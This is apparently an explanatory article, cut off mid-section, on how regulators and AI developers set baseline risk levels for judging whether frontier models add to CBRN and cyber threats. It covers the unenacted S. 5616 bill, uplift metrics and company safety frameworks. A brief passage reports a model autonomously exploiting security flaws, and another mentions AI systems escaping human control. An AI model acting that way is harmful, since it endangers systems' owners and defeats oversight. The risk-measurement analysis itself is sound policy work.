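# Setting a baseline risk level for judging whether frontier AI adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats

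## What a baseline risk level is and why a regulator would need one

In AI policy, a baseline risk level is a measure of how able people are to cause some serious harm without a particular AI model. It lets an evaluator judge whether the model adds to that ability, since a model that explains something dangerous may only repeat what people could already find in a library. The term comes from Section 5(c)(1)(C) of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill that Congress never enacted. The bill would have ordered a new federal official to "establish a level of baseline risk". This level would have measured the "ability of a person" to create any of five kinds of threat (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber) "without access" to what the bill calls a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

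A chemical threat comes from an attacker with a poisonous substance, such as a toxic gas that could be released in a railway station. A biological threat involves a toxin or a disease-causing organism, such as a virus that someone spreads to start an outbreak. Radiological and nuclear threats both involve radioactive material, but a radiological device only scatters it, perhaps over a few city blocks, while a nuclear weapon explodes through a nuclear reaction. A cyber threat is an attack through computers, such as malicious software that locks a hospital out of its records. The first four are usually abbreviated as CBRN.

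"Frontier model" commonly means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The bill uses a more precise definition, based mainly on computing power. A model is "covered" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, it is available to users in the United States, and it is either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

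### The definition phrase by phrase

The first phrase that needs interpreting is "ability of a person". The bill defines a person as "an individual or entity", which includes a lone amateur, an extremist group, a company and, arguably, a foreign weapons laboratory. Its findings mention both terrorists and hostile states. Abilities differ enormously across this range. A government with a nuclear arsenal has already built one without AI, so no model could exceed a baseline set at that government's level. If the baseline were instead set at the level of a curious undergraduate, it would be close to zero, and almost any useful answer would count as an increase. The bill gives no skill level, budget, team size or time limit that the official could use to choose between these baselines.

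"Ability" is also narrower than "risk". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Ability is only one part of that, and it leaves out how many people want to try, whether the police would stop them, and how many victims there would be if they succeeded. Read strictly, the "baseline risk" of S. 5616 is a baseline of capability, and someone would have to add those other factors to make it a level of risk in the ordinary sense.

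The loosest word is "threat", which is not among the fifteen terms defined in section 3 of the bill, though "alien" and "deploy" are. A person might create a threat by finishing a working weapon, obtaining the materials for one, or writing a credible plan. Far more people can write a plan than can finish a weapon, so the baseline would depend heavily on which meaning was used. The clause also joins the five kinds of threat with an "or" and calls for "a level", in the singular. Presumably the official would have set at least five levels, since skill at breaking into computer networks has little bearing on skill with disease agents, but that is a guess at what the drafters meant.

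"Without access" means that the person in the comparison lacks a covered frontier model but keeps everything else, including textbooks, search engines, colleagues, and any AI model below the 10^26 line. Senator Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the covered models as "still yet to be developed". On the sponsors' account, the comparison person of December 2024 could have used every chatbot on the market. The phrase also excludes all covered models, not only the one under review. A tenth covered model would therefore face the same comparison as the first, even if the public had been using the other nine for years. The drafters may not have noticed that they were choosing this rule over one that gives the comparison person whatever AI is already available.

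The neighbouring clause requires an evaluation of whether a model can produce outputs that pose these risks "in a manner that is increased compared to baseline risk". This comparison is difficult because it sets a model's output against a person's ability, and the two do not share a unit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a design for studies of harmful capability, separates the performance of people alone with ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people using the system. The bill's baseline measures people alone, while its test, as drafted, seems closer to measuring the system alone. To learn what the model adds, an evaluator has to compare people alone with people using it.

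### Baseline, uplift and risk

Suppose that 100 people without laboratory training each attempt a difficult task, with a month and full internet access, and 4 finish. The *baseline* is their 4% success rate. Suppose that 100 similar people attempt it with a new AI model and 9 finish. The *uplift* is the increase in ability that comes from access to the model, in this case from 4% to 9%.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if a person had not had the model. Nobody can observe it for any of the 9 people who finished, because they all had the model and cannot repeat the same month without it. A researcher can only observe a similar group that did not have the model, and must use that group's baseline in place of the counterfactual. If that group had less schooling to begin with, part of the gap between 4% and 9% comes from the difference in schooling.

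*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. *Absolute risk* is the total risk from all sources with the model in the world. Suppose that 10 groups a year attempt an attack, with the same chances of success as the volunteers. The expected number of successful attacks a year is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 without the model and 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 with it. The absolute risk is therefore 0.9 attacks a year and the marginal risk is 0.5. If the model also leads 10 more groups to try, the absolute risk rises to 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 and the marginal risk to 1.4, although the uplift for each group is unchanged. A regulator who measured only ability, as S. 5616 directs, would miss this increase.

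Regulators of older technologies often set limits on absolute risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which the probability of failures that prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations rely on marginal risk instead, and developers do not agree on the baseline. The review also warns that absolute risk can rise undetected when the baseline keeps shifting. Ten successive models might each add very little risk over the previous one, but the total increase could still be large.

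The word "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing usages. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that AI could give bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has applied it to changes in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a trial may well find no effect or a negative one, since a confidently wrong model can waste weeks of a beginner's time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends deriving it from an explicit risk model, which states how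 use of the AI would lead to harm.

### Difference and ratio

Even with an agreed definition, uplift is commonly expressed as a number in two ways. Let *p₀* be the share of people who succeed without the model and *p₁* the share who succeed with it. One measure is the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, in percentage points, and the other is the ratio, *p₁ / p₀*. For the volunteers above, the difference is 5 points and the ratio is 2.25. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as two invented cases show.

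| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 20 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |

Model A looks twice as worrying as model B by the ratio, but model B looks ten times as worrying as model A by the difference. If the harm per success is the same, the difference is the better guide, because the number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the difference. Koessler and colleagues use the difference in their example of a risk threshold, under which the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage must not rise by more than some number of percentage points. If model A concerns a pandemic and model B a nuisance, however, neither measure is enough to rank the models until someone multiplies by severity.

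Volunteers in a trial may succeed far more often than real attackers would, because the trial task is safer and shorter than the real one. A ratio, such as a finding that the model doubles the success rate, may therefore carry over to the real world better than a finding that it adds 20 percentage points. But the ratio is undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which is likely for a hard task and a small group. And when the baseline is already 60%, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, however good the model is.

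Much of the published evidence nevertheless comes as ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates results from earlier studies with human participants, including ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.16 for novices' accuracy in a computer-based biology study. A reader needs the baseline, *p₀*, to convert a ratio into a difference, which equals *(ratio − 1) × p₀*. Applied to a success rate, a ratio of 2.53 adds about 1.5 percentage points to a baseline of 1% and about 46 to a baseline of 30%.

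### Where the comparison came from

The idea of a baseline appeared in American policy before the term did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models partly by their effect on amateurs (Federal Register, 2023). One criterion was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. "Lowering" implies a comparison, but the definition gave no measure of how high the barrier already was. The criterion for cyberattacks was the capability to enable powerful offensive operations through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and it involved no comparison. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

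Researchers worked out the comparison in more detail during a dispute over open models, whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, credits an early policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others with advising people to consider marginal risk relative to closed models or existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into six steps. An analyst names the threat and the attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, presents evidence of the marginal risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

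The second step is needed because, without a baseline, an evaluator can overstate a model's risk and a developer can dismiss it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that open language models can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet. An evaluator who only counts dangerous answers would therefore rate an encyclopaedia as dangerous too. A developer, meanwhile, can answer any alarming result by saying that the information was already public, and nobody can check how much time or expertise it would have taken to use it. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven existing studies of misuse, they judged six incomplete, though they added that this did not make those studies wrong. In their own preliminary analyses in early 2024, they found low marginal risk from open models in automated bug-hunting, where attackers already had good tools, and considerable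 marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not measure models systematically against baselines.

The Senate bill grew out of a framework that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024. AGORA's copy of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, takes its 10^26 figure from the executive order, and proposes that developers obtain a licence before release. It includes neither radiological threats nor a baseline. Both appeared in S. 5616, which Romney, a Republican, introduced on 19 December 2024 with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan. The five sponsors were two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent. Romney hoped that the bill would be a "starting point for discussion".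 The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), praised the bill the day after its introduction but conceded that it came too late to pass in that Congress. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

The bill called for an Under Secretary of Commerce to design one evaluation, which every developer of a covered model would run before release. The sponsors called it a "take-home test". Using a common test is the practical reason for a regulator to set the baseline. If developers chose their own baselines, their results could not be compared, and each would have an interest in setting a high one, since the more a person can supposedly do already, the less the new model appears to add. The bill gave the Under Secretary a year to design the evaluation, in coordination with the Departments of Energy, Homeland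 Security and Health and Human Services, the National Security Agency and several other bodies. It did not specify how to measure the baseline.

### The decisions left to the regulator

To have something definite to measure, an official with this job would first have to decide what the comparison person may use, and in particular whether that includes the AI models already on the market. The official would then have to specify the threat scenario: who the person is, what training, money and time they have, which weapon or attack is involved, and whether the result that counts is a finished product or a plan on paper.

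The official then needs a number. It might come from the record of past attacks, staged attempts, models of the steps between intention and harm, or trials in which a control group works without the AI. Cyberattacks need separate treatment because criminals carry them out every day and leave plenty of evidence, whereas successful CBRN attacks are rare. Whatever its source, the number will become outdated. People who have never worked with AI are harder to find each year, and S. 5616 provided for a review of the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but not of the baseline.

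The official needs a usable baseline to decide how much uplift is too much, and whether to state the limit as a difference, a ratio or an amount of expected harm. The last decision is what the legal consequence should be when a model exceeds the limit. Under S. 5616, it could have been a ban on deployment, enforced by fines and prison terms.

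## Choosing what the comparison person may use

The same AI model can look dangerous or harmless depending on what the comparison person is allowed to use. Suppose 6% of people who use a new model complete some harmful task. The table below compares that figure with invented success rates for people with other kinds of help.

| What the comparison person has | Success rate | What the new model appears to add |
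|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 1% | 5 points |
| Today's internet search and nothing else | 2% | 4 points |
| Every kind of help available today except AI | 3% | 3 points |
| The developer's previous model | 5% | 1 point |
| A competitor's model | 6% | Nothing |
| Any AI now available | 6% | Nothing |

If a regulator banned every model that added more than 2 percentage points, it would ban this one if the comparison person had no current AI but allow it if they had any, even though the evidence about the new model is the same in every row.

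### Leaving current AI out

One option is to give the comparison person every kind of help except AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach, defining baseline risk as the risk when nobody uses large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. An evaluator can then measure everything that AI adds to a threat, but not how much of it comes from the model under review. In the table, users of the new model beat people without AI by 3 points, but the developer's previous model already accounted for 2 of them.

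A narrower option is to allow only internet search, which isolates what a model adds to public information. But real attackers also have textbooks, colleagues and people they can pay. A comparison person without these does worse than a real attacker would, so the model's contribution looks larger than it is. This baseline also becomes harder to maintain as search engines build AI into their results.

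A regulator can instead freeze the comparison at the technology of a past year. Later releases then don't change the standard, so a model tested in 2030 is held to the same one as a model tested in 2026. But threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, points out in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In the table, people without AI succeed 1% of the time with the tools of 2021 and 3% of the time with today's. If cheaper laboratory services explain the increase, a 2021 baseline wrongly attributes those 2 percentage points to the model.

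The choice of year also affects which AI tools the comparison person may use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, so a baseline set at 2021 excludes both, while one set at December 2023 includes them unless the regulator expressly rules them out.

### Letting current AI in

The comparison person could also use any AI already on the market. This baseline isolates the change that a release makes, which seems to be what someone deciding on that release needs, but it doesn't show the total danger. In the table, the new model adds nothing to existing AI, yet people with either succeed six times as often as people with the tools of 2021. Researchers who use this baseline should give both groups the existing models and only one group the new model. Attackers keep their old tools when new ones appear, and two models may be more useful together than either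 is alone.

Comparing a model with the developer's previous one is easier, because the developer has both and can run the same tests on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. This method shows how much one company's models changed between releases, but it doesn't show how dangerous the earlier model was. If a company's last release was reckless, an equally dangerous new model would appear to add no risk. A company releasing its first model has no earlier one to use as a baseline.

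A developer can also compare its model with a competitor's to isolate how much the release adds to the help already available from that competitor. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider this practice unusual. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths.

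Other industries compare new products with existing ones. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes as requiring that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This rule limits risk because it permits no increase and because a new train often replaces an old one. AI developers who accept a "small" increase follow a weaker rule, and each new model adds to those already in use.

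Koessler and colleagues also point out that a baseline with current AI is ambiguous, because it might include the developer's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. If a company's own systems count, it can raise its baseline just by releasing models.

### How a moving baseline drifts

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide the options into two types. The comparison person has no modern AI systems under a *pre-AI baseline*, and has the most risk-enabling models already available under a *post-AI baseline*. The paper's example of a pre-AI baseline is 2023-level technology, so the label depends on what counts as modern AI.

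Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which type of baseline applied. They also warn that post-AI baselines can hide small increases that add up. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed before any AI is available, each new model raises the success rate by a fifth, and a regulator forbids any model that raises it more than 50% above the baseline.

| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous rate | Increase over the original 1% |
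|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.44% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.73% | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.07% | 20% | 107% |
| 10 | 6.19% | 20% | 519% |

If the success rate starts at 1% and each release raises it by 20%, the rate after *n* releases is 1% × 1.2ⁿ. If the rule allows a 50% increase over the fixed baseline, the limit is 1.5%, which the third release exceeds. If the rule instead compares each release with its predecessor, every release passes. By the tenth release, 1,000 attempts produce about 62 successes instead of 10, and no developer has broken the rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

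A developer could also exploit the moving baseline by splitting one release into two. A single release that raised the success rate by 60% would fail the test, but two successive releases that each raised it by about 26.5% would reach the same level and both pass.

The fixed baseline prevents this drift, but it may penalise a developer whose model adds no risk. Suppose the third model goes on sale in a country without the rule, and attackers everywhere can use it. A fourth developer then offers a model that helps attackers no more than the third does. The fourth model fails the test at 1.73%, even though blocking it would not reduce the help available to attackers. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They do not ask developers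 to abandon post-AI baselines.

### The baselines in company policies

In late 2023, AI developers began publishing safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table draws on their extracts, the Frontier Model Forum's summary and OpenAI's later text.

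| Developer and date of text | What the developer compares its model with | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Tools available in 2021 | Judging help to novices with known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's model without comparable safeguards | Adjusting its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A fixed 2023 baseline | Assessing risk before safeguards |
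| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer's model without equivalent safeguards | Adjusting its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Adjusting its security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Judging whether a model makes a catastrophe newly possible |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Assessing the overall risk |
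| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Judging help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks |

OpenAI and Anthropic each used both types of baseline. They judged how dangerous a model was by comparing it with what was available in a past year, but could then compare it with a competitor's model when deciding how much protection it needed. Even a strict comparison with the past year may therefore have little effect on what the public can do with the model. Anthropic's original 2023 policy excluded other advanced AI systems from the baseline, whereas "2023" by itself doesn't make clear whether they are included.

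Amazon's wording is ambiguous in another way, because "existing tools" could mean search engines and databases, or it could include every chatbot on the market. Microsoft avoids this ambiguity for open-weight models by naming them.

Meta's standard is the hardest to exceed. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, and a catastrophic scenario requires one or the other. Neither model would be critical, because the scenario could still occur with the other one.

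Courts have met a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a miner who works at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that its conduct made no difference, but some courts would hold every owner liable. A regulator could similarly count any model sufficient to enable the harm, even if another model would also have been enough.

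Developers revise these documents often. Google DeepMind published versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. The September 2025 version removed a line saying that the company's adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it kept the provision on security levels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists a revised Meta framework dated July 2025, five months after the original. A company can change its own baseline more quickly than a regulator could amend a rule.

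In 2026, OpenAI was still using 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical capabilities. Under the 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for these capabilities if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, quotes this threshold. The same version used researchers' 2024 baseline for AI systems that speed up AI research, and no dated baseline for cyberattacks.

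OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the 2021 test as the second of three tiers for CBRN threats. The lowest tier compares the model with public information or search engines. The highest tier describes what a model can do, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new type of threat, and needs no comparison person. When OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

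The date may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra had come close to the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, still applied the framework and concluded that Astra had reached that level because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This test is absolute, so it needs no baseline, but it doesn't measure what Astra adds to the tools attackers already have.

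### Matching a competitor's safeguards

The clauses on competitors cover the situation where a company has a dangerous model behind strong safeguards and a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The company may then want to relax its own safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to act. Its 2023 policy had allowed for something similar only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Anthropic kept the change in its May 2025 version.

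OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, with more conditions. To relax its safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that the rival's model was dangerous and lacked comparable safeguards, conclude that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce it. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

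Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish these facts. It would need to know how capable the rival's model is, and developers have trouble judging even their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. The company would also need to know how well the rival's safeguards work, but rivals may keep them secret, and different methods can give equal protection. Competitive pressure also biases the judgement, since a company saves money if it decides that its rival is careless.

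OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival only partly limits the damage. If every other developer has the same clause, they can all lower their protection to just above that of the least careful company. One careless company could weaken protection across the industry, which Williams and colleagues describe as a race to the bottom. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in a baseline that includes systems competitors are only expected to release. Each company could justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others will be reckless.

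### Whether withholding available help prevents harm

The case for a post-AI baseline is that withholding help prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. In the first table, people succeed 6% of the time whether they use the new model or its competitor. Blocking the new model doesn't stop an attacker who uses the competitor's, but it deprives everyone else of the new model's benefits. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide rules.

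This argument assumes that attackers can freely swap one model for the other. Williams and colleagues say this requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An open-weight model, for instance, may need hardware and technical skill that a chatbot on a website doesn't.

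A hypothetical example shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose 100 people want to attempt an attack. Sixty know about an unsafeguarded model that gives them a 6% chance of success, and the other 40 use a popular chatbot whose safeguards limit their chance to 1%. The expected number of successful attacks is 60 × 0.06 + 40 × 0.01 = 4. If the chatbot's developer removes the safeguards to match the other model, everyone has a 6% chance and the expected number rises to 6. That is a 50% increase, even though the developer might report that it added nothing to what was already available.

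The argument is weaker still for accidents, because the risks from separate sources add up. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post that attacks the whole approach, describes a hypothetical laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous and has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic through poor security. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the monthly chance that at least one of them causes a pandemic is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, so the first laboratory's existence does not excuse the second. Williams and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that escape human control, where two risky models could double the chance of disaster.

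Deliberate CBRN attacks and cyberattacks fall between these cases. An attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from another, so the laboratory comparison overstates the danger of a second release. The post-AI argument is therefore strongest when the existing model is well known, easy to use and available for anyone to download, since its developer cannot take back downloaded copies. It is much less persuasive when the existing model runs only on a competitor's servers. The competitor may fix its safeguards the following week, and the company that copied its lower standard would then have the weakest safeguards on the market.

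### The baseline in S. 5616

Read literally, the U.S. Senate bill fits neither type neatly, because its comparison person may not use any covered model but may use any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. That person could use a chatbot trained with 9 × 10^25 operations but not one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, even if the two were equally helpful to an attacker. They could also use specialised biological design tools trained with less computing power than the threshold.

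The clause doesn't list what the comparison person has, so an official who preferred a baseline without any AI could argue that a person with no AI also lacks a covered model. But the drafters named only covered models, and a developer challenging a ban would say that Congress meant to let the person use other AI models.

The literal baseline would also rise over time, though more slowly than one that includes every model on the market. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, each year more of that capability will fall below the line and count as what a person can do "without access". A covered model that failed in its first year could then pass in its fifth with the same abilities, because smaller models could by then do the same things.

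Congress could also move the baseline by accident. After one of the bill's regular reviews of what counts as a covered model, it might raise the threshold to 10^27, perhaps to spare smaller companies the paperwork. Every model between 10^26 and 10^27 would then stop being covered and immediately enter the baseline. The remaining covered models would appear to add less risk, although they had not changed.

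The requirement that a covered model be accessible to users in the United States also has odd effects. A very large model that a foreign company offers only abroad would not be covered, so the comparison person could use it, even though the bill's findings concern hostile states and terrorists who might have such a model. Read literally, the requirement may also leave the model under review uncovered until its release, because ordinary users in the United States can't reach it before then. The drafters cannot have intended this, since the whole review takes place before deployment.

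For models above the threshold, the bill works like a pre-AI baseline, so risk could not drift upward over a long series of covered models the way it does in the ten-release example. But a later model could exceed the baseline even if it added nothing to what the public already has.

The official could still have taken that into account, because exceeding the baseline did not automatically lead to a ban. The bill said that the Under Secretary "may" prohibit a model that poses insufficiently mitigated risks to national security. The official could therefore have measured models against a baseline without covered AI, then separately considered whether a ban would keep anything from attackers. To make the measurement repeatable, the office would have needed to publish a dated list of the tools and AI models that the comparison person may use.

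## Specifying the person, the threat and the result to be measured

The baseline depends on more than a dated list of permitted tools, because two people with the same list can have very different chances of success. Suppose the task is to grow a harmless microbe and confirm its identity without a frontier model. A French teacher with two free weekends and a kitchen will almost certainly fail, so the baseline is near 0%. It is near 100% for a microbiology student with a university laboratory and a whole term, who will probably succeed.

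S. 5616 does not describe the person, so the regulator would have to specify training, money, time, the number of people, their access to a laboratory or computer network, and their intent. Some of these can substitute for others, since money buys skilled help and extra time lets a person try again after a failure. Intent matters even when measuring ability, because it determines what counts as success. Someone who wants to frighten a town can stop much sooner than someone who wants to kill hundreds of people. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, add that access to a model may strengthen intent by making an attacker more confident of success.

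### From the novice to the state

A novice has no specialist training and may not know what to ask. A science graduate can follow a published method but may never have done the particular work. An expert team includes people who have done similar work and own the equipment, and a state can add secret data and years of funding.

AI helps these people in different ways. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by the practical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into real capacity. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, can get around the checks that stop outsiders. States may gain less relative to what they could already do, but a small improvement in a state's capability can matter more.

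The group whose success rate rises by the largest proportion doesn't always cause the most additional harm. Suppose a model raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from 0.1% to 0.3%, and each success injures 100 people. Tripling the novices' rate adds an average of 2 successes and 200 injuries. Suppose the model also raises the success rate of 10 expert teams from 20% to 25%, and each of their successes injures 10,000 people. Raising the experts' rate by a quarter adds an average of only half a success, but 5,000 injuries.

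Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues nevertheless think evaluators should pay attention to low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from an AI model, and can still do substantial harm. The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which relies on estimates rather than observed attacks, current AI increased risk most in a phishing scenario with the least capable attackers. Otherwise, the risk models showed no clear link between an attacker's skill and the amount of uplift. A regulator who measures uplift only for novices therefore can't assume that more skilled attackers gain less.

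AI companies mostly measure how much a model helps novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes a threshold that the Forum's members share with small variations. A model crosses it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Members fully agree only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, and each company decides what "significantly" means. The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough for an attack, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

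The companies' definitions, as the Forum recorded them in May 2025, describe quite different people.

| Developer | The person | What the person achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anyone who is not a subject-matter expert | Reliably produces and deploys a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic, lower level | People with a basic science or technical background, funding and up to a year | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon |
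| Anthropic, higher level | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Substantially better weapons development |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft, "High" level | A person with a scientific or technical education, or a PhD-level expert | A known threat for the former, a novel one for the latter |
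| OpenAI, "High" level | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A known biological or chemical threat |

Only Anthropic gave a time limit. A thief who stole a finished weapon would meet Anthropic's description but not Amazon's, because Anthropic's uses "or" where Amazon's uses "and".

### Turning "non-expert" into an entry requirement

A phrase like "limited scientific expertise" is too vague for selecting volunteers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights produced in July 2026, replaces it with a minimum and a maximum level of training for each type of weapon.

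| Domain | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology or a related life science | An unfinished degree in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished physics or related degree that included radiation or nuclear coursework |
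| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

These limits are easy to check, but the reasons for them are less certain. The researchers exclude complete beginners on the grounds that they could not act on a model's instructions, which is true only while models are poor at teaching. A model that could guide a beginner would be more dangerous than one that could only guide a student, and a study that excludes beginners would miss the difference.

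The researchers exclude experts. This makes sense because most company policies are about whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. Part of the researchers' reasoning is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect, but it shouldn't in a trial with a control group, because equally skilled people work with and without the model. A regulator who also worries about expert teams needs a second baseline for them.

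Volunteers may also differ from the attackers they represent. The Threshold Exceedance researchers recruited partly through professors and student mailing lists, and gave each volunteer a page-long profile of the attacker's life and motives. The profile helps a student imagine the role, but it doesn't reproduce an attacker's persistence or fear of arrest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, cautions that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. If employees make up the control group, the baseline will be too high for the general public.

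*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that even the testing method implies a kind of attacker. An automated test involves no human attacker, while expert "red-teaming", in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, may show what a specialist could do with it. A regulator cannot learn from either method how a novice would manage without the model.

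### Setting the limits of the threat

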